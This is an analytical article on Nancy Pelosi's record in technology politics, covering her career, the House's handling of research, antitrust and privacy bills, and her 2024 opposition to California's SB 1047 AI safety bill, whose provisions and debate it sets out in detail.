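# Nancy Pelosi's career in technology politics, from San Francisco's House seat to SB 1047

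## Pelosi's offices, her city and the California delegation

Nancy Pelosi is a Democratic politician who has represented San Francisco in the US House of Representatives since June 1987. She led the House Democrats for twenty years and was Speaker from 2007 to 2011 and again from 2019 to 2023. In August 2024, when she no longer held a leadership post, she opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the most expensive AI models. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, then represented San Francisco in the state senate. He won her House seat in November 2026, and she will leave Congress in January 2027.

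As a member of Congress, Pelosi had no formal part in passing SB 1047, a state bill, but her opinion of it mattered because Democrats controlled the legislature and Gavin Newsom, the governor who had to sign or veto it, was a Democrat and a former mayor of her city. Two of the companies Wiener aimed the bill at, OpenAI and Anthropic, also had their headquarters in her district. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he said that no one had "delivered more for San Francisco and the state of California" than Pelosi, according to KQED's *Nancy Pelosi Leaves Congress After 38 Years, Defining Generations of Democratic Power* (2025). The remark gives some idea of her standing with him, but it is not evidence that he vetoed the bill because of her.

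Members of Congress can also displace state law by passing a federal law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. In 2003, for example, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which displaced most of a stricter California law against unsolicited commercial e-mail before that law could take effect. A state law stands until Congress acts, whatever its members think of it, but a representative who argues that a subject belongs to Washington shares the power to preempt state law on it.

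### From party organiser to Speaker

Pelosi was born in Baltimore in 1940, the daughter of a congressman who later became the city's mayor. She moved to San Francisco after her marriage and worked her way up through the Democratic Party as a volunteer, organising and raising money for other people's elections before she held public office. *PELOSI, Nancy (1940-)*, her biography in the Voteview database of congressional votes, lists her as chair of the California Democratic Party from 1981 to 1983 and finance chair of the party's committee for US Senate campaigns in 1985 and 1986.

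Sala Burton, who held the San Francisco seat and wanted Pelosi to succeed her, died in February 1987. Fourteen candidates entered the special election. One of them, the city supervisor Carol Ruth Silver, said of Pelosi in a televised debate that "she's never met a payroll", and others, according to KQED, dismissed her as a wealthy dilettante. Her main rival was Harry Britt, also a supervisor and the candidate of the Democratic Party's left. On 7 April Pelosi won 36 percent of the vote to Britt's 32, a margin of 3,919 votes, and in June she beat the Republican Harriet Ross in the run-off by more than two to one.

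She never had a close race again. In nineteen re-elections, her share of the general-election vote ranged from 72 percent (in 2008, when the anti-war activist Cindy Sheehan ran against her) to 87 percent. Because her seat was safe, Pelosi could spend her time and her donors' money on colleagues. In the 2000 and 2002 campaigns, she gave more to other congressional candidates than any other member of Congress did. Those contributions helped her in 2001, when House Democrats chose her over Steny Hoyer of Maryland as minority whip, the deputy who counts and gathers votes. In November 2002 they elected her minority leader over Harold Ford Jr. by 117 votes to 29, making her the first woman to lead either party in either chamber.

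Democrats won the House in the 2006 elections, and Pelosi became Speaker in January 2007. After they lost it in 2010, she stayed on as minority leader for eight years, which is unusual for a Speaker who has lost the majority, and became Speaker again in January 2019. She won her last election as Speaker, in January 2021, by 216 votes to 209. After Republicans regained the House in 2022, she gave up the party leadership to Hakeem Jeffries of New York but kept her seat. House Democrats gave her the title Speaker Emerita, which she had devised herself, according to USA Today.

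On 6 November 2025 she announced in a video addressed to San Francisco that she would not run again. Wiener was already in the race, as Fortune (2025) reported, as was Saikat Chakrabarti, a former aide to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

### What a Speaker can do, and what remains afterwards

In practice the Speaker decides which bills the House votes on. Part of this power comes from presiding over the House. The Speaker recognises members who want to speak or make a motion, and appoints the House's members of conference committees, which settle differences between House and Senate versions of a bill (Congressional Research Service, *The Speaker of the House*, 2015).

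The Speaker's other powers come through the party. According to another Congressional Research Service report, a Speaker chairs the panel that assigns the majority's members to committees, and nominates the majority's members of the Rules Committee and its chair. The Rules Committee drafts the terms for considering most important bills on the floor, including the length of debate and which amendments members may offer. A bill the Speaker dislikes can therefore die without a vote. Members can force a vote against the Speaker's wishes only if a majority of the whole House signs a petition, and few in the Speaker's own party want to sign.

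By tradition, a Speaker rarely votes or joins in debate, and she sits on no standing committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2017 edition of *The Speaker of the House*. This makes her views harder to trace than an ordinary member's. For the years when Pelosi was Speaker, the bills that came to the floor, and the form they took, are a better guide to her views.

Roll Call's *Pelosi's ground-breaking legacy as a power broker* (2025) describes her leadership as top-down and says she furthered a trend of centralising power in the Speaker's office. John Boehner, the Republican who succeeded her in 2011, said that no other modern Speaker had wielded the gavel "with such authority". He was speaking at the unveiling of her portrait, where praise is expected, but her last two years as Speaker partly support his claim. Her majority was so narrow that she could lose only a handful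 of Democrats on a party-line vote, yet the House passed most of President Biden's programme.

Fundraising is not a formal power of the Speaker, but the office attracts donors, and the money buys a good deal of loyalty. Roll Call cites a New York Times estimate from late 2022 that Pelosi had raised $1.25 billion for the party over two decades. That total covers donors of every kind, so it does not show how much came from technology companies.

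When she left the leadership in January 2023, she lost control of appointments and the House floor. She kept her vote, one of 435, along with her endorsement, her donors and a reputation for knowing how to win. At the end of 2025, after she announced her retirement, she still had more than $9 million in three political committees, according to filings that the Washington news site NOTUS reviewed.

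In July 2024, after Biden's poor debate against Donald Trump, Pelosi said on television that "time is running short" for him to decide whether to run, although he had already said that he would. He withdrew later that month, and KQED credits her with successfully nudging him. Many other Democrats were pressing him too, but few could do it in public with the same effect. Her statement on SB 1047 came the following month, when her party had just seen how much influence she had. In San Francisco, her influence had limits. She endorsed the supervisor Connie Chan as her successor, but KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reported on election night that Wiener was well ahead of Chan.

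### San Francisco and its neighbours

Pelosi's district has had four numbers (the 5th, then the 8th, then the 12th, and since 2023 the 11th), but it has always covered most of San Francisco. Its economy has changed far more than its boundaries. In 1987 the city relied largely on banking, corporate offices and tourism, and the computer industry was about forty miles south.

That began to change in the 1990s, when web publishers and internet start-ups moved into the old warehouses south of Market Street. Salesforce, which sells business software over the internet and later became the city's largest private employer, started there in 1999. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78 percent from its peak in March 2000 to October 2002, and many of the young companies failed. Twitter started in the city in 2006, Airbnb in 2008 and Uber in 2009. In 2011 the city exempted companies from part of its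 payroll tax if they settled in a run-down stretch of Market Street, largely to keep Twitter from leaving.

OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. By the autumn of 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion and Anthropic at $183 billion. Household incomes give a rough idea of how four decades of growth in the technology industry changed the city. The median was about $55,000 in the 2000 census and about $143,000 in recent figures for Pelosi's district. Prices nearly doubled over that period, so the real increase was about a third.

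Silicon Valley proper lies in other members' districts. At the time of SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren, in the House since 1995, represented much of San Jose. Anna Eshoo, a member from 1993 until she retired in January 2025, represented Palo Alto and Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters. Ro Khanna, a member since 2017, represented Cupertino, where Apple is based, and Santa Clara, where the chip designer Nvidia is based. All three are Democrats. Their districts had the older hardware and search companies, while Pelosi's had the two best-known companies devoted wholly to building AI models.

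These members were among the 40 Democrats who held seats in California's 52-member House delegation in 2024, and those 40 made up nearly a fifth of all House Democrats. Pelosi had been the delegation's dean, its longest-serving member, since 2017. A dean cannot direct the other members, but a position that she shared with Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna would look like the view of the people who knew the industry best.

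### The China trade vote of 2000

Bay Area members did not always agree about what the industry wanted. In 2000 President Clinton asked Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations, the ordinary tariff treatment that most countries receive. A 1974 law required the president to renew this treatment every year, and Congress could refuse. China was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Clinton wanted to end the annual review.

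Technology companies strongly supported the bill. On 3 April, nearly 200 chief executives, including those of Microsoft, Intel, IBM and HP, wrote to members of Congress that it was "the most critical vote" they would cast for the industry that year. In the letter, which the Council on Foreign Relations reprints in *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China*, they argued that China had agreed to drop tariffs on most information technology products and to stop making foreign companies hand over their technology as a condition of entry. Without the bill, they warned, China could deny American firms those benefits while European and Asian competitors received them. ITI, the trade association of the leading computer companies, made the bill one of its top priorities for the year.

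The House passed it on 24 May by 237 votes to 197. Pelosi voted no (U.S. House of Representatives, *Final Vote Results for Roll Call 228*, 2000). Lofgren and Eshoo voted aye, but most of the other Democrats from around San Francisco Bay voted no. Democrats as a whole opposed the bill by 138 to 73. Pelosi had campaigned for human rights in China since the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. In an article for USA Today on the eve of the vote, Pelosi (2000) discussed Tibet, political prisoners and weapons sales before trade.

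Pelosi made her trade argument as a friend of the industry. In *U.S. Shouldn't Yield To Unreasonable Demands of China*, published in the San Francisco Chronicle in March 2000, she counted herself among those who "have long been advocates for our high-tech community". She wrote that China had promised to stop the piracy of American software and other works in 1992, 1995 and 1996, and had kept none of these promises. She cited an industry estimate of $10 billion in losses from 1995 to 1998. She worried most about the technology that China demanded from companies in exchange for access to its market. The executives thought the new agreement would end such demands, but Pelosi saw no reason to believe that China would keep it.

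In a floor speech on 15 May, *Permanent Normal Trade Relations with China* (2000), Pelosi proposed continuing trade under one more annual renewal, during which China could show that it meant to comply. She also objected that China had not yet settled its terms with the European Union. The Europeans signed within days, which resolved that objection.

Henry Waxman, a fellow California Democrat, made a stronger case against Pelosi's position in the *Congressional Record* (2000). He had voted against China's trade status every year to protest its human rights record. He now supported the bill, arguing that China would enter the WTO whatever the House did and that the yearly threat to cut off trade had become empty. If Waxman was right, Pelosi was fighting to keep leverage that the United States no longer had. John Dingell of Michigan, who sided with Pelosi, answered that negotiators had still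 not settled how the WTO would enforce China's promises, and that Congress should see those terms before it gave up its annual vote.

At the height of the internet boom, Pelosi had opposed what technology companies most wanted from Congress that year. But her dispute with the executives was about what would be good for their companies, and the bill imposed no new obligations on them.

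## Technology bills while she was Speaker: research money, platforms and privacy

During Pelosi's first speakership, most Democrats saw technology companies as allies and wanted the government to pay for the science behind their products. By her second, many also wanted to regulate the companies. The House passed every major research bill of those years, but it never voted on the main antitrust bill aimed at the largest platforms or on the first comprehensive privacy bill in two decades to clear a committee.

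### Public money for research

In November 2005, as minority leader, Pelosi presented the Innovation Agenda, which House Democrats had drawn up after meetings with technology executives and academics. They promised to double the National Science Foundation's (NSF) budget within five years. The NSF pays for much of the country's university computer science research. They also promised 100,000 new scientists, engineers and mathematicians, a permanent tax credit for corporate research, and affordable broadband for everyone.

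The America COMPETES Act of 2007 turned part of this into law. The National Academies had warned in 2005 that the United States was losing its lead in science, and President Bush had proposed his own increases in research funding, so the bill had support in both parties. The House approved the final version 367 to 57 on 2 August 2007, and Bush signed it a week later. The act authorised $33.6 billion over three years for research and education, set the NSF's budget on a path to doubling, and created ARPA-E, an agency for risky energy research. It did little for AI, though it updated the federal programme for high-performance computing. Pelosi had made the subject a party priority before she became Speaker, and she treated the act as the fulfilment of the Innovation Agenda. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress later appropriated less than the act allowed.

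Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, who chaired the House science committee, introduced the National AI Initiative Act in March 2020, and Congress folded it into the annual defence bill. President Trump vetoed the defence bill that December, partly because it left in place websites' legal protection from liability for what their users post. Pelosi called the veto "an act of staggering recklessness" and scheduled a vote to override it. The House voted to override by 322 to 87 on 28 December, and the Senate by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day 2021.

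The AI provisions authorised more than $6 billion over five years, mostly for the NSF. They set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI work and a task force to plan shared computing power for academic researchers, an idea Eshoo had championed. They also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Pelosi mainly helped by getting the defence bill through. Her objections to the veto concerned soldiers and national security, so they provide little evidence of her views on AI.

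She had more to do with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Senate had passed a bill on competition with China in 2021, and Pelosi's House passed a longer one in February 2022, by 222 to 210, with almost no Republican support. Months of talks failed to reconcile the two. When the Senate passed a slimmer version on 27 July, she put it to a vote the next day, and it passed by 243 to 187. The act provided about $52 billion for making and researching semiconductors, plus a 25 percent tax credit for chip factories. It also authorised large increases in science funding, including for a new NSF directorate with AI among its priorities. Companies that took the factory grants had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years.

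### Facebook and the end of self-regulation

Pelosi had long been on good terms with the industry. Technology firms had given her political efforts more than $1.3 million over her career, according to a Center for Responsive Politics count that NPR reported in *Pelosi's Relationship With Big Tech Shifts As Privacy And Antitrust Questions Mount* (WNYC, 2019). But Russia's use of social media in the 2016 election had soured many Democrats on the companies.

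In May 2019 a video altered to make Pelosi sound drunk spread on Facebook. Facebook took more than a day to flag it as false, then limited its distribution but left it up. Pelosi told KQED that Democrats had thought of Facebook as a company the Russians had "unwittingly exploited", but that its refusal to remove a known falsehood showed it had been a willing enabler. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, phoned her, and weeks later she had not returned the call. He described the delay in flagging the video as an "execution mistake", but her complaint was about the decision to leave it up.

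On 3 June the House Judiciary Committee (2019) announced a bipartisan investigation of competition in digital markets. Pelosi tweeted that day, "The era of self-regulation is over." VICE News' *Congress just said tech's least favorite words* quotes the tweet and her warning about economic power "in the hands of a few". The investigation opened days after the video circulated, but David Cicilline of Rhode Island, who led it, told NPR that it was part of a broader Democratic effort against concentrated economic power, and that Pelosi had been "very supportive" when he consulted her beforehand.

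### The antitrust bill that never reached the floor

The investigation lasted 16 months and covered Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple. It ended in October 2020 with a 450-page report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2022). In June 2021 the Judiciary Committee took up six bills that grew out of the investigation. The main one, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depended on them. Google, for instance, could not have ranked its own restaurant reviews above Yelp's just because they were its own. The committee approved the bill 24 to 20, according to the Benton Institute's *Google, Facebook Pressure Falls Short as Antitrust Measures Advance in House Committee*.

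Pelosi was sympathetic to the antitrust legislation but did not commit herself. She told reporters that both parties had concerns about the consolidation of power and that the legislation was "an attempt to address that", according to Competition Policy International's *US lawmakers advance break up antitrust bill*. The New York Times reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had phoned her to ask for a delay, and that she had pressed him to name specific objections. She did not slow the committee down, but she never put the bill to a vote of the whole House in the eighteen months that followed.

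Some California Democrats were one obstacle. Lofgren, Eric Swalwell and Lou Correa voted in committee against a companion bill, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which could have forced companies to sell parts of their business. Karen Bass of Los Angeles voted to send the bills on but wanted more work done before they reached the floor, as Axios' *Key House committee clears antitrust bills in middle-of-night blitz* (2021) reported. Other California Democrats supported the central bill. GovInfo's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, the official record of the bill, lists Barbara Lee, Katie Porter, Judy Chu and Mark DeSaulnier as cosponsors, along with Hakeem Jeffries, who would succeed Pelosi as party leader. The bill also had Republican cosponsors, so Pelosi could have lost some Californians and still passed it.

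Most accounts of the bill's failure concentrate on the Senate, where the Judiciary Committee approved a similar bill 16 to 6 in January 2022. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader there, promised a vote by early summer but never held one, so no roll call shows how much support the bill had. Supporters insisted that they had the votes and blamed Schumer, according to HuffPost's *Big Tech And Its Congressional Allies Kill Most — But Not All — Antitrust* (2022). The industry campaign Don't Break What Works (2022) replied that the bill had never had the 60 votes that most Senate legislation needs, because members of both parties worried about its effects on privacy, security and content moderation.

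Others blamed lobbying for the failure. Cook and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met senators in person. In the Los Angeles Times' *How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022), Chris Coons of Delaware described "dozens and dozens of TV ads". Truthout's *Schumer accused of caving to Big Tech* cites the consumer group Public Citizen's figure of nearly $277 million for the opponents' spending. Companies do not have to divide their lobbying reports by bill, so the sum spent against this one is uncertain.

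Pelosi gave no public explanation for waiting to hold a House vote on the bill. One plausible reason is that a vote before the Senate acted would have forced Democrats to take sides on a bill that might then fail. The Judiciary Committee did not file its formal report until 21 December 2022, according to Plural Policy's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2021). By then, congressional leaders had left the bill out of the year-end spending package, its last realistic chance of passing.

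In September 2022 the House did pass a narrower antitrust bill, by 242 votes to 184. The bill raised the fees companies pay when they seek approval for the largest mergers, gave federal antitrust enforcers more money, and let state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts they had chosen. Lofgren objected to the provision on state cases, arguing that it would affect every kind of business, according to the Office of Joe Neguse's *Big tech antitrust bill championed by Ken Buck and Joe Neguse*. The objection of one senior Californian was therefore not enough to keep a technology bill off Pelosi's House floor. But the bill strengthened enforcement of existing law and added no new rules for how platforms treat their competitors.

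### What the privacy bill would have done

Pelosi left a much clearer record on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the Democratic chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote with the committee's senior Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington. Earlier attempts at a national privacy law had stalled because Republicans wanted federal law to displace state laws and Democrats wanted people to be able to sue companies that violated their privacy. The ADPPA gave each party a limited version of what it wanted.

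The main requirement was what privacy lawyers call data minimisation. A company could collect, use or pass on personal data only as far as was reasonably necessary to provide what the customer had asked for, or for one of seventeen permitted purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) lists its other main provisions:

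- People could see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of targeted advertising. Companies could not aim such advertising at anyone under 17.
- Companies needed express consent before transferring sensitive data to others, with some exceptions.
- Companies could not use data in ways that discriminated by race, sex or other protected characteristics. The largest data holders would have to assess the harms that their algorithms might cause and send the results to the Federal Trade Commission.
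- The commission, state attorneys general and state privacy agencies could enforce the law. After two years, injured individuals could sue for damages.

On 20 July 2022 the committee approved the bill 53 to 2. Both opponents, Eshoo and Nanette Barragán of San Pedro, were California Democrats. Five other Californians voted for it, though one, Doris Matsui of Sacramento, said she would not support it on the floor without changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022). "I had my head handed to me on a platter," said Eshoo, who had offered an amendment to spare any state law that gave consumers more protection. Only Californians voted for the amendment.

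### What California stood to lose

California's legislature had passed the country's first comprehensive consumer privacy law in 2018. In 2020 voters strengthened it by ballot initiative and created an agency to enforce it. Residents could tell a business to stop selling or sharing their data, including through a browser setting that sent the request to every site they visited. The federal American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have displaced state laws "covered by" its provisions, apart from sixteen exempt categories and a few named statutes. Californians would have kept their right to sue over data breaches, but the state would have lost most of the rest of its privacy law.

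Many of the lost provisions had federal equivalents. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*, a detailed defence of the bill, concedes that the ADPPA would have displaced the "do not sell" button, the browser signal and the state's own rules on access and deletion, but identifies parallels to each in the federal text. Other provisions had no close match. California's law required the agency to write rules letting people opt out of profiling and automated decisions, while the ADPPA relied on companies to assess their own algorithms. The initiative also barred the legislature from weakening the law without another public vote. Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind the initiative, called this a "one-way ratchet". Congress cannot bind its successors in this way.

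The speaker of the state assembly wrote to Pelosi in July to make the state's case, and a group of state senators did the same in August. In *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the California Privacy Protection Agency argued that federal law should set minimum protections that states could add to. It pointed out that federal laws on medical records, financial privacy and video rentals already worked that way. The Supreme Court had overruled Roe v. Wade in June, ending the federal right to abortion, and the agency said that states now needed room to add protections as new threats appeared.

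On 25 August, 48 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups that supported the bill, including the NAACP and the Consumer Federation of America, also wrote to her to ask for a vote. In EPIC's *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), they warned that failure to act in that Congress might set back privacy legislation for years.

Pelosi answered on 1 September (Office of Nancy Pelosi, *Press Releases*, 2022). ACA International (2022), a trade association for debt collectors, reprinted most of her statement. She praised the committee, especially for the new right to sue. But she said that Newsom, the privacy agency and other state leaders had pointed out that the bill "does not guarantee the same essential consumer protections" as California's laws. She said that those laws and a new state bill on the design of websites that children use had to stay in force, and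 that states needed the freedom to respond to "rapid changes in technology". She promised to work with Pallone on California's concerns.

Some news reports took this as a refusal to hold a vote on the bill as it stood, but her words were softer, and The Hill's *Pelosi expresses concern about how bipartisan data privacy bill could hinder California* noted that she had not dismissed the bill entirely. The distinction made little practical difference, because she would probably lose the Republicans if she held out for California's exemption. Two Republicans on the committee had already warned that they would reconsider their support if the section on state laws changed. Duball reported in *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act* that McMorris Rodgers replied that California, "the home of Big Tech", should not dictate the rules for everyone else.

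### Whether she was right to hold it back

Pelosi had argued that the bill protected Californians less than their own law did, and that states needed freedom to respond to new technology. The first argument was weaker. Three advocacy groups that supported the bill compared it with California's law on 25 points and found it stronger on 14, roughly equal on nine and weaker on two. The groups were not neutral, but they and their allies gave specific reasons. California's law mostly relied on people to opt out, while the ADPPA limited what companies could collect. California's law also let people sue only over data breaches and did not deal with discrimination. Even Danielle Citron, a privacy scholar who publicly defended Pelosi for holding the bill back, thought the ADPPA was stronger, according to Brookings.

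Her second claim holds up better, because it does not depend on which law was stronger in 2022. In *Evaluating the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), Caitriona Fitzgerald and Alan Butler, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), agreed that a federal floor was still the best approach, but noted that no bill built on one had even reached a committee vote in more than twenty years. They added that blocking the ADPPA would not protect California's law, since a later Congress could override it with something weaker. Brookings objected on practical grounds that a floor would require someone to decide, provision by provision, which of two long and differently structured laws protected people more.

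Kirk Nahra, a privacy lawyer, suggested to Duball that the federal law could stand alone for five or ten years, after which states could go further. Negotiators did not adopt this or any other compromise. Pallone and McMorris Rodgers still hoped for a vote after the November elections, but none came. Bloomberg Government's *Outlook for Big Tech Bills Dims as Omnibus Excludes Key Measures* (2022) reported that the December spending package contained no part of the bill. Like Pelosi, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was an obstacle. She said the bill had "major enforcement holes", and she could have stopped it even if the House had passed it.

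Later events have lent some support to both sides. McMorris Rodgers proposed a similar bill in 2024, but the committee cancelled its session on it after House Republican leaders objected. In 2026 House Republicans proposed the SECURE Data Act, which would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions, a broader test than the ADPPA's. It would let companies use data for any purpose compatible with one they had disclosed, and leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Pallone (2026), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, contrasted it with the ADPPA, which he said had been meant to exceed the strongest protections of any state. The bill is close to what Brookings predicted in 2022, when it said a Republican House would offer less privacy protection and displace more state law.

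The states used the freedom Pelosi had defended, and the number with comprehensive privacy laws rose from five at the time of her statement to more than twenty by April 2026. In January 2026 California opened a service that lets residents tell every registered data broker, the companies that trade in personal information, to delete their records in one step. More than 280,000 people used it in the first few months, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026). Pelosi's decision helped preserve California's freedom to make its own privacy rules, but people in states without comprehensive privacy laws went without the protections the ADPPA would have given them.

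### When she backed binding rules

By resisting the ADPPA, Pelosi kept binding rules in force in California, where many technology companies were based, rather than shielding those companies. The industry widely supported the bill, the Los Angeles Times reported, and sceptics suspected that companies wanted it to head off California's law before enforcement began in July 2023. Pelosi sided with the states again in 2025, when she joined opposition to a federal AI moratorium.

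Pelosi readily brought research funding and extra money for antitrust enforcers to the floor, but the House never voted on either of the two bills that would have set broad national rules for technology companies. Both faced trouble in the Senate and had critics among California Democrats. She handled them differently, depending on what her state's leaders wanted. On privacy, the governor, the state's privacy agency and the legislature's leaders all asked her to protect an existing California law, and she publicly took up their case. On antitrust, the delegation was split and California had no comparable law to defend, and she let the bill wait. Two bills are too few to establish a pattern, but on both she went no further than California's leading Democrats had already agreed to go.

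## The 2024 fight over SB 1047

California's state leaders had been united against the ADPPA, but SB 1047 divided the state's Democrats. Most Democratic state legislators supported the bill, several senior California Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Newsom said little in public until it reached his desk.

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Opposition grew over the summer, especially among venture capitalists and companies that released their models for others to modify. In August, Wiener accepted amendments, several of them proposed by Anthropic, in the same week that Pelosi came out against the bill.

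### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered new versions made by fine-tuning such a model (training it further on additional data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Wiener's office said that any model above the threshold would be substantially more powerful than the models that existed at the time.

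The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if a person would be committing a serious crime by doing the same thing. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. The bill did not hold a developer responsible if its model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere.

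Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut the model down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. The developer had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and other sensitive passages. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill protected employees who reported dangers, and it set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

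The August amendments mostly softened enforcement. The earlier version would have required developers to certify their compliance to a new Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury, and would have let both the attorney general and the state labor commissioner sue, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The final bill dropped the division, the perjury penalty and the labor commissioner's power to sue. It also replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law.

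Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that the attorney general could sue after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. Some less exact reports suggested that the attorney general could no longer act until a catastrophe had happened. The penalty in such a suit could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the penalties could reach $10 million and then $30 million.

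### Lofgren's objections

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued in a letter to Wiener on 7 August that researchers did not yet have reliable tests for whether a model could cause critical harm, so the law would depend on standards that did not exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought the bill neglected present harms, such as discrimination and sexual deepfakes, in favour of hypothetical ones. She also warned that companies would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what strangers did with them, and that no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could switch off. She added that companies might leave California or withhold their models there, as Meta had recently done with some of its models in Europe.

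Wiener (2024) answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that the largest developers had already promised the White House to run safety tests, and that NIST, the federal standards institute, had just published draft guidance. If legislators waited for complete clarity, he argued, they would never act. The legislature was addressing deepfakes and discrimination in other bills, about 30 of which were still pending. He answered the concern that companies would leave by noting that the bill applied to any developer that did business in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

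Wiener was right that the off-switch requirement covered only models the developer still controlled, not copies that others had downloaded. Lofgren had a better case on open models. If an outsider fine-tuned a covered model for less than $10 million, the original developer kept some responsibility for the result. The developer owed only reasonable care and was not automatically liable for misuse, but a cautious company could still have decided that releasing a model was not worth the risk. Lofgren also had a good point about testing. A company can promise to run the best tests available, but it is harder for a court to decide whether those tests were good enough when experts disagree.

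On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) names the others as Eshoo, Khanna, Barragán, Correa, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas and Ami Bera. The group conceded that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation. An Assembly committee approved the bill with the amendments the same day.

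Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, this time to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the state Assembly. They praised the amendments but still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They argued that the federal government should stop people from making biological weapons with AI by controlling the physical tools, because a California law could not keep someone in another state from posting a dangerous model online. They also wrote that they had defended California's privacy laws against preemption, but that the federal interest in this subject was substantial and states "should defer to the federal legislative efforts".

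### Pelosi's statement

Pelosi opposed the bill in a press release dated 16 August 2024, *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*. In its best-known line, she wrote that many in Congress considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

She began by writing that President Biden had taken the lead on AI and that both chambers of Congress had brought in academics, entrepreneurs and others early on. A bipartisan House task force led by two Californians, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte, was continuing the work. But she also wrote that Congress was still considering "if and what standards and guardrails" to legislate. Wiener had already told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that cosponsored the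 bill, replied to Pelosi and the eight signers in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi wrote that if they thought the federal government should handle the subject, they should pass a federal law, which could override California's.

Wiener and Gandhi had the stronger argument. The task force issued recommendations in December 2024, and no binding federal law was close to passing when Pelosi wrote. She also didn't go as far as Lofgren and Eshoo, who concluded that the state should defer. That position would have been awkward for her because she had defended state privacy laws in 2022.

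Her second argument was that colleagues who knew the subject opposed the bill. She cited a letter from Lofgren expressing "serious concerns" and another signed by Eshoo and Khanna. Lofgren and Eshoo had worked on AI legislation for years, so it was reasonable to give their views weight. Both letters addressed the bill as it stood before the amendments, which Pelosi did not mention. Gandhi objected that the signers had also misread the bill. They had written that it would make developers follow NIST guidance that did not exist, but the bill did not require developers to follow the guidance, and NIST had published some in July. Gandhi added that 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill in a recent poll, though responses on such a technical measure depend heavily on how the pollster describes it.

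Pelosi then referred readers to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work on image recognition helped start the modern AI boom. Li had written in Fortune on 6 August that the bill would hurt those already at a disadvantage to the largest companies, "the public sector, academia, and 'little tech'" (quoted in CalChamber, 2024). CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, also opposed the bill. University researchers could not afford to train a $100 million model, so the bill would not have regulated them directly, but Li was concerned that they depended on models that big companies released openly. This was also Lofgren's best point.

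Other researchers disagreed with Li. The day after her article appeared, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks. Li was also starting an AI company, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. This business interest does not make her wrong. But experts were divided over the bill, and Pelosi presented one side's view as the view of experts in general.

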